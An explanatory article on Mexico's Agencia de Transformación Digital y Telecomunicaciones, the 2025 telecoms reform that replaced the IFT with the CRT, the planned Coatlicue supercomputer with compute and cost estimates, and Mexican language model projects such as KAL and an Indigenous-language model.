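# Mexico's Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones and Sheinbaum's AI plans

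## The agency, its head and the telecoms powers it gained in 2025

The Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones (ATDT) runs the Mexican federal government's digital services and makes its telecommunications policy. It began work on 1 January 2025, three months into Claudia Sheinbaum's presidency. Its first head is José Antonio Peña Merino, a political scientist whom the press usually calls Pepe Merino. A July 2025 reform put the country's telecoms regulator inside the agency. The ATDT is involved in Sheinbaum's main public AI projects, including Coatlicue (a planned national supercomputer), an AI training centre and the Chapultepec Principles on AI ethics. It shares some of this work with Secihti, the federal science ministry.

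The government tends to present such projects at the president's morning press conference, the *mañanera*, but the agency gets its powers from laws and decrees in the Diario Oficial de la Federación, the federal gazette, and its money from the annual budget. The law can come months after the announcement. Sheinbaum named Merino as head of the future agency on 26 June 2024, according to N+'s *José Antonio Peña Merino, Titular de la Agencia de Transformación Digital*, before she took office and five months before the agency existed in law.

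### A ministry in all but name

Congress created the agency by amending the organic law of the federal administration, the statute that sets which ministries exist and what each may do. The Diario Oficial de la Federación published the amendment on 28 November 2024 as the *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024). The decree lists the agency 22nd among the ministries, after 21 secretariats.

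The new agency took over the staff, money and equipment of the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional, the previous digital strategy office. It also took over the telecoms network and the Mexsat satellite operation from Financiera para el Bienestar, a state financial and telegraph service. Five bodies moved under its supervision but kept their own identities: the postal service, the space agency, the regulatory improvement commission, the research centre INFOTEC and Promtel, which promotes investment in telecoms.

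The same decree turned the national science council into a ministry, the Secretaría de Ciencia, Humanidades, Tecnología e Innovación (Secihti), which Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez heads. Secihti inherited the council's resources and all its public research centres except INFOTEC, which specialises in information technology. Mexico's public computing capacity has therefore been split between Secihti and the agency from the start, and the later AI projects involve both.

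Congress's decree ruled out budget increases for the reorganisation, so any new post had to be converted from an existing one. The agency did get its own line in the federal budget, number 55, as *PEF 2025, los dos nuevos Ramos Administrativos* (2024), from the Chamber of Deputies' public finance centre (CEFP), explains.

Data Noticias' *¿Quién es José Antonio Peña Merino?* (2024) reports that Merino has a doctorate in political science from New York University, has taught at CIDE and ITAM (two Mexican universities strong in the social sciences), and helped found Data Cívica, a data organisation, and the company Data4.MX. He and Sheinbaum were appearing together at public forums by 2017, when she governed Tlalpan, a borough of Mexico City. As head of the city government, she created the Agencia Digital de Innovación Pública, which Merino ran before taking the federal post. The federal agency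 looks much like a national version of it, with telecoms added.

### What it can require of other ministries

The *Reglamento Interior de la Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2025) sets out the agency's internal rules. It dates from January 2025, and Sheinbaum amended it that September. Two national coordination offices carry out most of the agency's work. One handles digital services, the simplification of paperwork and the government's public helpline. The other handles cybersecurity, data centres, telecoms policy and satellites. A data intelligence directorate reports directly to Merino's office.

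No unit in this structure has AI in its name. The closest to an AI unit is the data directorate, whose tasks include inventorying federal data, setting common technical standards for databases and analysing large data sets for policy. The infrastructure directorate runs the agency's data centres and must build a shared government cloud from computers that ministries already own.

The agency's hold over the rest of the government is stronger than that modest chart suggests:

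- Its head may enter any federal database that an agency project needs.
- Ministries need its authorisation to develop software.
- It issues a technical ruling on their purchases of computing and telecoms services.
- It must approve a ministry's choice of IT chief before the appointment.
- Its cybersecurity audits of other federal bodies carry binding recommendations.

The data-sharing system excludes national security information and the main public security databases, although the data directorate may analyse security data together with the authorities responsible for it. The agency works with states and municipalities mostly through agreements. A law against red tape, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2025) on 16 July, made the agency the national authority for simplification and digitalisation but left each state and municipality with an authority of its own.

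The agency's powers probably mean that a ministry must get its approval before building or buying an AI system, even without an AI law. These powers cover software and purchasing, but they don't set rules for what an AI system may do to a citizen.

Most people encounter the agency through digital identity. The 2024 decree put it in charge of policy for a single government login, which the government offers as Llave MX. The login is based on the CURP, the population registry code that every resident has. The interior ministry remains in charge of the identification service, so it and the agency share responsibility for the biometric CURP, which links the code to a person's physical features.

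### From the IFT to the CRT

None of this made the agency a regulator. The Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones (IFT), an autonomous body outside the president's chain of command, regulated telecoms.

The first step towards closing the IFT, the telecoms regulator, was a constitutional amendment. The Diario Oficial de la Federación's decree on *simplificación orgánica* (2024), published on 20 December, rewrote Article 28 of the Constitution. It made the federal executive, acting through whichever ministry makes telecoms policy, responsible for regulating the radio spectrum and the networks, and for granting and revoking concessions (the licences to operate). Competition matters in the sector would go to a separate antitrust authority. The IFT's closure depended on laws that Congress still had to write, with a term of 180 days from when they took effect.

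Sheinbaum sent the telecoms bill to Congress on 23 April 2025, according to *Reconfiguration of the Telecommunications Sector*, a briefing for the law firm Pérez-Llorca by Mancera de Arrigunaga, Fuentes Cataño and colleagues (2025). The bill would have had the agency regulate the sector directly, without a commission. Senate committees approved it the next day.

The bill went back to committee on 28 April after objections about censorship and personal data, according to Pérez-Llorca's Spanish briefing, *Reconfiguración del Sector de Telecomunicaciones* (2025). The Senate held five public discussions with specialists between 8 and 22 May. The committees took up a revised text on 27 June, the full Senate passed it on 28 June, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in general terms on 1 July. The law appeared in the gazette on 16 July and took effect a day later, as Alarcón (2025) reported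 in *Telecom Reform Published; IFT to Be Dissolved*.

The censorship dispute was about an article on blocking digital platforms. The April design would have given this power to a body that answers to the president, so the issue of blocking was hard to separate from that of independence. The Cámara de Diputados' text of the *Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025) still defines "digital platform", but blocking one is not among the 14 powers that Article 9 gives the agency or the 58 that Article 10 gives the new regulator. The regulator does have the narrower power to suspend, after a warning, broadcasts that break the rules on audience rights or children's programming.

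The objection about personal data was less successful. El Cronista's *Nueva ley en México* reports that the new law requires companies to keep user data for two years and hand it over within 24 hours of an official request. It also reports that authorities may request a phone's real-time location without a judge's order. Opposition politicians and civil society groups attacked the location rule as a step towards a surveillance state. The government defended it on grounds of security and law enforcement.

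The biggest change between April and July was a new body, the Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones (CRT). According to the Wikipedia entry *Telecommunications Regulatory Commission*, it would exist only once the Senate had confirmed five commissioners and Sheinbaum had picked one of them as chair. The president, not the commissioners, issued the CRT's internal regulation through the *Decreto por el que se expide el Reglamento Interior de la Comisión* (2025), published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación on 25 November 2025.

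### Who decides what

The law divides the IFT's former responsibilities among three bodies. The third is the Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio, which the amended competition law in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2025) names alongside the CRT. It took over the IFT's competition powers in telecoms and broadcasting, as Chambers' *Reform to the Mexican Federal Economic Competition Law* sets out.

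| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Telecoms, satellite and broadcasting policy | ATDT |
| National spectrum programme | ATDT, in coordination with the CRT |
| Spectrum auctions and the fees for concessions | CRT |
| Granting, renewing and revoking concessions | CRT |
| Interconnection charges between networks, when companies cannot agree | CRT |
| Declaring a firm dominant and setting special obligations for it | Antimonopoly commission |
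| Detailed rules to carry out those obligations | CRT |
| Coverage programmes and the national internet plan | ATDT |
| The state's own satellite capacity | ATDT |
| Requisition of networks by the state | ATDT |

Under the Constitution, the state awards commercial spectrum concessions by public tender, but it assigns public-use concessions directly to public bodies that want to run networks, on condition that they make no profit. The CRT handles both types of concession.

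The president nominates the five commissioners, and the Senate ratifies them by a majority of those present. They serve staggered seven-year terms and cannot serve again. Candidates need three years' experience in a related field and must not have held a management post in a regulated company in the past five years or high political office in the past three. If the Senate rejects two nominees in a row for the same seat, the president appoints a third person without ratification. She also chooses the chair for a three-year term, renewable once.

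The rules for removing commissioners are the weak point in their independence. Article 23 lets a simple majority of the senators present dismiss a commissioner whenever the president requests it. The article also allows dismissal for a serious administrative offence or a criminal conviction, but the president's request needs no grounds. The coalition that amended the Constitution in December 2024 needed two thirds of the votes in each chamber to do so, so it should have little trouble reaching a simple majority in the Senate.

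### Was it worth doing?

The government's first argument for abolishing the autonomous regulators is that it saves money. The December 2024 decree wrote "republican austerity" and the removal of duplicate offices into Article 134 of the Constitution, and earmarked the savings from the abolished bodies for a pension fund. The argument is weak in telecoms and competition, where two new regulators replaced the IFT and the old competition commission. There may be savings in salaries or buildings, but the duplication argument fitted the April bill, which did not include the new telecoms regulator (the CRT), much better than the law that passed.

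Coverage is the stronger argument, because private companies have little reason to wire up poor and remote places. In her first annual review, in September 2025, Sheinbaum set out a plan for heavy state intervention to close those gaps. Convergencialatina, in *Sheinbaum's digital plan and the end of the IFT* (2025), expected the plan to be carried out through the agency and the CRT. Under the new law, the agency writes the national internet plan and must set yearly targets for connecting public sites, while the CRT can attach coverage duties to concessions. A critic can fairly answer that a policy ministry could do most of this planning alongside an autonomous regulator.

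The case for coordination is that one ministry can now align policy, public networks and the permits companies need to put up masts and lay cable. The agency's 2025–2030 programme also aims for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on outside suppliers. But the final law divides responsibility more than the bill did. *Mexico Reforms its Telecommunications and Broadcasting Law* (2025), by the American law firm FisherBroyles, discusses the division between the agency and the commission under the heading "Dual-Agency Risk". Companies must also deal with the antimonopoly commission.

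Critics care most about independence. The statute does give the CRT technical, operational and managerial independence, requires it to hold public sessions and publish each commissioner's vote, and allows commissioners to meet companies only in logged interviews. These rules protect the CRT against capture by industry, but much less against pressure from the president, and several other provisions weaken its independence. Article 8 allows the federal executive to issue the sector's general rules without going through the commission. Under the agency's internal regulation, as amended in September 2025, the agency's finance office coordinates the CRT's budget, its lawyers represent the CRT in court and its projects unit directs the CRT's public communications. Courts cannot suspend a telecoms decision while they hear a challenge to it, unless it imposes a fine or a forced sale of assets, and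 this limit is harder to accept when the regulator works for the government.

The trade argument is a version of the same complaint. According to the Wikipedia entry, the government created the CRT because of a fear that the April bill broke the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which required Mexico to have an independent and autonomous telecoms regulator. Whether the commission meets that requirement depends on how strictly "autonomous" is read. The CRT sits inside a ministry, and the president can have its members dismissed by simple majority, so it is much less autonomous than the IFT was, though clearly better than no commission.

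The remaining objection is that the state now both regulates the telecoms market and competes in it. Under the agency's internal regulation, its satellite directorate must study new business models for the government's satellite services to win more customers, and the agency can set the terms on which public companies sell network capacity. The same agency writes telecoms policy and houses the regulator. However, the law defines a duty of "competitive neutrality", under which public ownership must not distort the market, and the antimonopoly commission, which is outside the agency, holds the power over dominant firms.

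In April 2026 Sheinbaum ordered the transfer of the Mexsat satellite assets to Promtel within the fiscal year, with the agency overseeing the move, as Convergencialatina reported in *ATDT to oversee transfer of Mexsat assets to Promtel* (2026). How far this separates the satellite business from the agency, the regulator's parent body, depends on who supervises Promtel. The November 2024 decree put Promtel under the agency, and the constitutional decree three weeks later moved it to the infrastructure ministry. If it is still there, the transfer puts some distance between the operator and the regulator, but the president could reverse it by another order. A better test of the regulator's independence would be a CRT ruling that costs a state operator money, followed by seven years without reprisals against the commissioners who voted for it.

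## Coatlicue, the planned national supercomputer

Coatlicue is a public supercomputer that the ATDT and Secihti plan to build in the north of Mexico City. Sheinbaum's government presented it on 26 November 2025 and named it after an Aztec mother goddess. By early October 2026 the project had a technical committee, a site and a partner in Barcelona, but soil studies and permits were still under way.

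### The announced machine

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors wired together to work on one problem. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, do most of the arithmetic in many supercomputers and in AI. Supercomputer speed is usually measured in petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second).

According to Secihti (2025), Coatlicue would have 14,480 GPUs in about 7,500 chassis and a speed of 314 petaflops. Merino put the public investment at about 6 billion pesos, or $326.6 million (SpaceDaily, *Mexico unveils plan to build Latin America's biggest supercomputer*, 2025). Rosaura Ruiz, the science minister, said the project would take 24 months from planning to start-up.

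| Machine | Country | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Largest existing machine in November 2025 | Mexico | 2.3 |
| Pegaso | Brazil | 42 |
| Coatlicue (planned) | Mexico | 314 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1,809 |

Coatlicue would be about 137 times as fast as Mexico's largest machine, 7.5 times as fast as Pegaso, and about a sixth as fast as El Capitan. El Capitan led the TOP500, the twice-yearly world ranking of supercomputers, when Sheinbaum presented the plan. The figure of 2.3 for Mexico's largest machine comes from Fortune's *Mexico reveals ‘Coatlicue’* (2025).

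Coatlicue's lead in the region has probably shrunk already. *The IPN* (Chávez Fragoso, 2026) names a newer machine, Harpia, as Brazil's most powerful. *Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that Jorge Luis Pérez, who runs the agency's infrastructure office, said in October 2026 that the nearest machine in the region had about a fifth of Coatlicue's planned speed. That would be about 63 petaflops, rather than 42.

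The budget looks small for 14,480 GPUs. It comes to about $22,500 per GPU, which also has to cover the building, power supply, cooling and network. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, commonly sold for more than that by itself. Unless the government finds much cheaper chips, it will have to buy fewer or spend more.

The speed works out at about 21.7 teraflops (trillion operations per second) per GPU. That is ordinary for double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need, but very slow for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, in which an H100 reaches nearly 1,000 teraflops. The official announcements don't state the precision, but it is fairly safe to infer that the figure is for double precision. The national university did specify double precision for a far smaller cluster it is buying, which must reach at least 3 petaflops (UNAM, 2026).

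Coatlicue's announced speed of 314 petaflops may have come from MareNostrum 5, the main machine of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Mexico's partner in the project. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico’s eagerly awaited supercomputing program launches* gives the same speed for MareNostrum 5. The Spanish machine has 4,480 GPUs, 10,000 fewer than the number announced for Coatlicue. The planners seem to have used it as a template, and the extra 10,000 could even be a mistake. This is a guess, but it fits what Luis Alfonso Villa Vargas, one of the project's technical coordinators, told Chávez Fragoso in April, which was that the agency and BSC were still defining the architecture.

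The announcements name no chip supplier, tender or purchase contract. Intel signed a memorandum on semiconductors, supercomputing and AI with the science ministry in July 2025 (Secihti, 2025), and AMD signed one on 18 August 2026. AMD says its agreement covers training, workshops and shared projects, and mentions Coatlicue only as an example of the government's work.

The 6 billion peso figure is also unsettled. In September 2026 the agency was still calling it an estimate, according to SinEmbargo's *La supercomputadora "Coatlicue" comenzará a construirse este 2026, reafirma la ATDT* (2026).

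### What it could train

Officials want Coatlicue for AI as well as for simulations, so the size of model it could train matters. A training run never gets a machine's full theoretical speed, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run one. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, that gives:

314 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 operations

This is about what OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in 2020. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would take about 25 years. Anthropic says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so that figure is on the high side for a leading model.

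The estimate understates Coatlicue's capacity for training if 314 petaflops is a double-precision figure, because AI companies train language models in much lower precision. At that precision, the same chips might run 10 to 30 times as fast, and 10^26 operations would take between ten months and two and a half years. A 30-day run would reach between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, roughly what Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 2024.

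All of this assumes that nobody else is using the machine. Coatlicue could easily train a mid-sized national language model, but training a frontier model would occupy the whole machine for most of a year even under the best assumptions.

### Schedule and site

Riviera Maya News reported that a specialised committee would choose the site in January 2026, and Vocero's *Presentan ‘Coatlicue’, la supercomputadora más poderosa de México y América Latina* (2025) reported that work would start the same month. By spring there was still no site, and Mexico News Daily expected construction to begin in the second half of the year.

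The technical committee finally formed on 5 June. Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026) gives the site as the Zacatenco unit of the Instituto Politécnico Nacional (IPN), a large public technical university. The next day, Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* reported that the project would start in August and be completed within two years.

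Some of that week's headlines went much further. Sánchez's *Instalan Supercomputadora Coatlicue en Zacatenco del IPN; buscan fortalecer soberanía tecnológica* (2026), in El Universal, says in its headline that the supercomputer was being installed, but the photo caption says that Ruiz and Merino installed the supercomputer's technical committee. The Spanish verb *instalar* can mean setting up a committee or installing a machine, which probably explains the mistake.

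On 11 September the agency promised only that construction would begin "this year". Merino presented progress at the *mañanera* on 24 September, according to Vanguardia's *Pepe Merino anuncia avances de la supercomputadora Coatlicue durante conferencia de Sheinbaum* (2026). In early October Pérez told a radio programme that the project was at the soil study and permit stage, and that the agency was working with the state electricity company and the grid operator to secure the power supply.

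The meaning of the 24-month timeline has changed. In November 2025 it ran from planning to start-up, which implied a working machine in late 2027. By 28 December, Secihti (2025) was giving 24 months for construction, starting in 2026. If builders break ground in December 2026 and take two years, Coatlicue will be ready at the end of 2028, about a year later than first promised. The delay is not very surprising, since a month was too short to find a site for a machine that needs about 20 megawatts of power. It leaves less time before Sheinbaum's term ends in 2030.

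Officials have also named two different hosts. In June they said the site belonged to the IPN, but in October Pérez placed it at Cinvestav, an advanced research centre. Both have campuses in the Zacatenco area, and Cinvestav's full name ends in "del Instituto Politécnico Nacional", so both accounts may well describe the same land. However, Cinvestav has its own director and takes part in national computing projects separately from the IPN. Cinvestav's Zacatenco campus is the best answer for now, because Pérez's account is later and more specific, and he is in charge of the agency's infrastructure.

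If that is right, the institutional arrangements still need to change to reflect it. The agency signed its collaboration agreement with the IPN in June, and Cinvestav has no seat of its own on the technical committee.

Mexico City is an odd choice given the criteria that Mexico News Daily listed in spring: water, energy, low seismicity and good connectivity. The capital has the connectivity, and Zacatenco has many of the engineers. But the city is short of water and prone to earthquakes, and much of it stands on an old lakebed, so the soil studies could affect both the cost and the schedule.

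### Who runs it and who may use it

In November 2025 the government promised a governing board headed by the agency and Secihti, with members from the public, scientific and private sectors. In June it set up a technical committee that includes the agency, Secihti, two public research centres (INFOTEC and IPICYT), UNAM, the IPN and the Tecnológico Nacional de México, a network of public technical colleges. The navy, the social security institute (IMSS), the tax authority (SAT), two state development banks and BSC supply technical advisers. The government listed no private companies as members or advisers, and it did not mention the board in its June statement.

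Merino described four uses for the machine:

- Public problems that need a lot of computing.
- Scientific research in strategic sectors.
- Support for entrepreneurs.
- Paid computing services for private companies, under a "self-sustaining" model.

The first public users are likely to be the weather service, the SAT and the IMSS, which already have projects under way with BSC. El Economista's *La supercomputadora Coatlicue estará en la unidad Zacatenco del IPN* (2026) adds the state oil company Pemex, which would use Coatlicue to process seismic data.

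The announcements don't specify how the committee will divide computing time among all these users. Vocero's *El IPN Zacatenco será la sede operativa de la Supercomputadora Coatlicue* (2026) reports that federal agencies, public universities and research centres will have free access to simulation results, which is less than free time on the machine. A university that wants to run its own model will have to compete for computing time with a tax authority and an oil company that have much more political influence.

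Merino said in November that Coatlicue is not meant for storage, so each agency will keep its information in its own data centres. This avoids storing tax and medical records in one place, but agencies will still have to send records to the machine to analyse them, and private customers will use the same hardware.

"Self-sustaining" could mean that private customers cover the cost of the time they buy, or that their fees keep the whole machine running. A rough calculation shows the difference. Replacing a 6-billion-peso machine every five years costs 1.2 billion pesos a year. Running it at 20 megawatts adds about 350 million, assuming electricity costs 2 pesos per kilowatt-hour. Divided across every GPU for every hour of the year, the total is about 12 pesos ($0.67) per GPU-hour, before salaries and repairs.

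Private customers could probably pay that for their own share. If they bought a quarter of the time and had to cover the entire cost, the price would rise to about $2.70, close to what many commercial clouds charged for an H100 in 2025. The agency would then have to win enough customers from established cloud companies, at similar prices, to keep a quarter of the machine busy all year. The treasury is more likely to pay for the public work.

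### Barcelona and the national cluster

Secihti's *México avanza en la construcción de la Supercomputadora más grande* (2025) describes a memorandum of understanding that INFOTEC, IPICYT and BSC signed on 19 November 2025, a week before the presentation of Coatlicue, with Merino as a witness. The memorandum created the Mexican Supercomputing Centre, a research unit inside BSC where Mexican specialists use MareNostrum 5 to work on public problems.

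This part of the programme already exists. Researchers from the weather service began working at BSC in March 2026 to standardise Mexico's weather data. The centre has since added projects on false invoices and IMSS appointments. The idea is to move such work to Coatlicue once it is running, and to have people who know how to use it by then.

The Barcelona unit uses a Spanish computer, BSC is helping to define Coatlicue's architecture, and the components will come from abroad. In the November statement, Secihti nevertheless called the future machine "100 per cent Mexican" and said that the Barcelona unit would process data with total sovereignty. It would be more defensible to say that Mexico would own the machine and decide who uses it, which is still a real gain over borrowing time on computers abroad.

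Mexico added two broader agreements in September 2026. Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced a memorandum that builds on earlier agreements, including one between BSC and the IPN to link Latin American supercomputing with Europe's. Mexico also signed a memorandum with China on research, training and technology transfer, and Secihti (2026) lists supercomputing among the subjects of that cooperation.

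Coatlicue is supposed to lead a network of smaller machines in Mexico. On 18 June 2026, the agency and the science ministry signed a letter of intent for a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI (Secihti, 2026). The other members are five universities (UNAM, UAM, and the universities of Puebla, Guadalajara and Sonora) and four research centres (IPICYT, CICESE, CIMAT and Cinvestav). The IPN is not listed as a member, although the government had named it as Coatlicue's host less than two weeks earlier.

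UNAM's rector, Leonardo Lomelí, said that the letter proposes expanding computing resources on the basis of scientific merit and expected impact. If the cluster adopts that rule and Coatlicue follows it, researchers outside the capital would have a better claim to time on the machine, but a letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to do so. The cluster has one practical advantage over Coatlicue, because its members can start by connecting computers they already have.

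### Power, chips and people

Villa Vargas, who is part of the project and works at the IPN's computing research centre, described its practical difficulties to Chávez Fragoso in April. The machine needs about 20 megawatts of power and a water cooling system. Engineers then have to spend months connecting the processors, cable by cable.

Coatlicue's announced power figure may be too high. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts and delivers roughly four times as much speed per megawatt as Coatlicue would on its announced figures. A machine with chips from 2027 should be at least as efficient as one from 2024, so the government could either save electricity or get considerably more than 314 petaflops from the same supply.

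Water use is harder to judge without a design. A closed loop recirculates its water, while cooling towers lose much of theirs to evaporation. UNAM chose liquid cooling without water for its new cluster, so there are alternatives, but a cooling system for a 3-petaflop machine may not suit one a hundred times larger.

Villa Vargas was most cautious about the chips. Global demand is so high that Mexico must order about eight months ahead, and in April the technology it would buy was not yet on the market. He expected the government to sign contracts in 2026 and receive the components in 2027. Waiting for newer chips is sensible, but the government announced a GPU count and a price before it could know which GPU it was buying.

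That choice will also determine what the machine is good at. Many weather and physics models need fast double-precision arithmetic, while language models need fast low-precision arithmetic, and some recent AI chips give up some double-precision speed to gain low-precision speed. A chip that suits the weather service may be poor value for training a language model.

The official plan is to staff Coatlicue by training Mexicans in Barcelona before it opens. Villa Vargas described two-year postdoctoral posts at BSC, doctorates at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and undergraduate specialisation at the IPN, which has about 50 researchers in supercomputing. Someone who started a two-year post in 2026 would be back in 2028, in time for the revised schedule. The agency will then have to compete with private employers to keep these people.

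Chávez Fragoso adds that the project has to convince the country that the money was well spent. Villa Vargas's best argument was about oil. When he worked at the Mexican Petroleum Institute, its head of exploration told him that a model which raised the chance of striking oil by 10% would pay for all the research he would ever need. This is believable because deep-water drilling is so expensive, but it is an argument for better seismic modelling, for which Pemex could rent computing time. The argument supports owning Coatlicue only if Pemex and the other public users keep the machine busy. Aztec Reports' *Coatlicue* (2025) likewise identified managing and using the machine as the real challenge.

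Villa Vargas expects Coatlicue to need an update every five years, as similar machines do elsewhere. Older hardware could then move to other parts of the country and form a network of regional centres. If the first version starts operating at the end of 2028, its replacement will be due in 2033, and a different president will have to fund it.

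## Plans for a Mexican language model, an AI laboratory and AI training

Coatlicue could train a mid-sized language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, but the Mexican state does not seem to be building one. The economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, has promoted a model called KAL, but a private company is developing it. Sheinbaum presented a plan for a National AI Laboratory in April 2025, but the laboratory does not appear to have opened. The public AI training centre is further along and has thousands of graduates.

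### KAL and the other private models

Ebrard announced a Mexican language model in July 2025 and presented KAL that November, according to Rodriguez Cortes (2025), chief executive of the company Lawgic. Neither Sheinbaum nor Merino seems to have announced a model of the government's own.

Saptiva, a Mexican technology company, is developing KAL. Mexico Business News' *Mexico Unveils KAL to Boost Data Sovereignty, Local AI* reports that KAL will integrate about 500,000 datasets to give it local context. It is hard to tell from that number how much data KAL will use, because a dataset can be a ten-row table or a whole library, and developers normally measure training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). The description fits a model trained from scratch no better than it fits a system that looks up Mexican data when it answers a question.

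Rodriguez Cortes complained in December 2025 that Ebrard had presented KAL without technical documentation, code or benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Without them, nobody outside Saptiva can tell how much of KAL is new, or whether it handles Mexican Spanish better than a free foreign model. Ebrard has publicized KAL, but it isn't clear whether his ministry has also given it money or computers.

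I'AM is a separate product from IAMEX, a company based in Cancún. Mexico Business News' *Mexico Launches First Fully Local AI Assistant* (2025) describes IAMEX's chatbot as the first that a company has created and run entirely in Mexico. Riviera Maya News reported that a Mexican team spent a year on it, with Nvidia's backing, and added tools for image generation, computer vision and search.

It is unclear whether IAMEX trained the underlying language model from scratch. A year spent integrating tools sounds more like work on top of an existing model. El Publicista reports that the company has 6 megawatts of installed capacity, enough to power about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could train a mid-sized model in a few weeks. But IAMEX may own far fewer chips than it could power.

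The newest project covers Mexico's roughly 68 Indigenous languages. Monarca Lab and the Brazilian company WideLabs announced in November 2026 that they were training a model on them, and Monarca Lab's founder, Jessica Peña, expected results in a year, according to El Economista's *Entrenan en México modelo de lenguaje con IA* (2026). WideLabs earlier built a Portuguese model that takes Brazil's regional varieties into account, and public justice institutions there use it to guide people to legal services.

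A week later, *México prepara nuevos desarrollos de inteligencia artificial para 2027* (Vazquez, 2026) reported on a private language model planned for 2027, with some government collaboration. It would build on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of downloadable models. The source was again Peña, president of México IA+, the industry event where she had announced the Indigenous-language model. The two are probably the same project, since the person, the event and the expected date all match.

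The public sector has produced much less. In a research proposal from INFOTEC, the research centre under the agency, *Modelo de lenguaje para el español sensible a la región* (Ruíz Velázquez, 2024) describes a model that would recognise how people speak in different Spanish-speaking countries, of which Mexico is only one. The agency's AI Factory, a team that builds tools for public services, has 20 specialists, according to *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones* (Aguilar Alcántara, 2026). That would be a small team for building a national model even if they had no other work.

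The government's National AI Plan, which the agency drafted in April 2026 but which attracted little attention until September, does not seem to change this. The summary in Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) includes Coatlicue, the training centre, the AI Factory and two data centres, but no national language model or laboratory. Salazar (2026), in *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)*, praises the plan as realistic and well structured, but points out that it has no legal force and no mechanism for carrying it out. Later in September, specialists were still complaining that Mexico had no national vision for developing its own AI, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026).

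### From a base model to a national model

Training from scratch is the most ambitious way to make a national model. The developer starts with random values for the parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what the model learns) and trains the model on trillions of tokens. This produces a base model, which continues a text well but follows instructions poorly.

Continued training starts with somebody else's base model and trains it on more text of a particular kind, such as Mexican newspapers, laws and court rulings. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, to change how a model behaves. It works well for tone, format and specific tasks, but less well for adding knowledge. CEPAL's *El Uso de los Modelos Fundacionales en los Procesos de Producción* (2025), from the UN's economic commission for Latin America, also lists prompting, or giving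 the model instructions without changing its parameters.

The computing needs differ enormously. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The table applies it to a model with 40 billion parameters, assuming H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and a rental price of $2.70 per hour.

| Method | Training text (tokens) | Operations | H100 hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
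| From scratch | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 million | $4 million |
| Continued training | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 17,000 | $45,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 2.4 × 10^19 | 17 | $45 |

These are the costs of one successful run. Failed runs, experiments and salaries could make the first figure several times higher. In fine-tuning, almost all the money goes to paying the people who write and check the examples.

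The first row is close to the real case of ALIA 40B, Spain's public language model, which BSC trained from scratch on MareNostrum 5. In December 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública released a version that follows instructions. By then, six centres had developed uses for the ALIA models in areas such as law, emergency management and news verification.

Four million dollars is a little over 1% of Coatlicue's announced budget. Even at several times that price, the government could have rented the computers for a national model in 2025 without waiting for its own machine. So a lack of computing power probably hasn't held the project back. It would also need a team, a large collection of text and a ministry willing to take responsibility for it.

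The training text may be the hardest of these to get. Filtered collections of Spanish web pages contain hundreds of billions of tokens, and Mexican pages are only part of that. A Mexican model trained from scratch on 9 trillion tokens would therefore learn mostly from foreign text, much of it in English. Continuing to train an existing model makes better use of a limited Mexican collection, because the base model already handles Spanish well.

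This is even more true of Indigenous languages, many of which have very little written text online. A developer has to build on what a larger model has learned from other languages and then collect new material with the speakers, which is slow work that a faster computer does little to speed up.

The Nemotron project is the only Mexican plan with a stated starting point, an existing model that it would adapt. KAL and I'AM could each be adapted from an existing model or trained from scratch.

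### Is a national model worth having?

Ebrard argues that a national model would give universities wider access to AI tools, which would help train people and spread the technology across industries. Free foreign models already offer much of this, and a university that lacks computers can't run a Mexican model any more easily than a foreign one.

Control of data is a better reason, but it depends more on where a model runs than on who trained it. The tax authority could run a foreign model in its own data centre without any tax record having to leave the country, while using a Mexican model through a foreign cloud may well send records abroad. IAMEX promotes I'AM as keeping all data in Mexico, but it could offer the same with an adapted foreign model.

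The case for inclusion is even stronger, because foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve a language with a few thousand speakers. Peña told AFP that the Indigenous-language model is meant to avoid leaving communities behind. In the same report, however, AFP noted that speakers tend to live in poor places without access to technology. A model would therefore help them mainly through clinics, courts and government offices that use it on their behalf, or through a public service's phone line.

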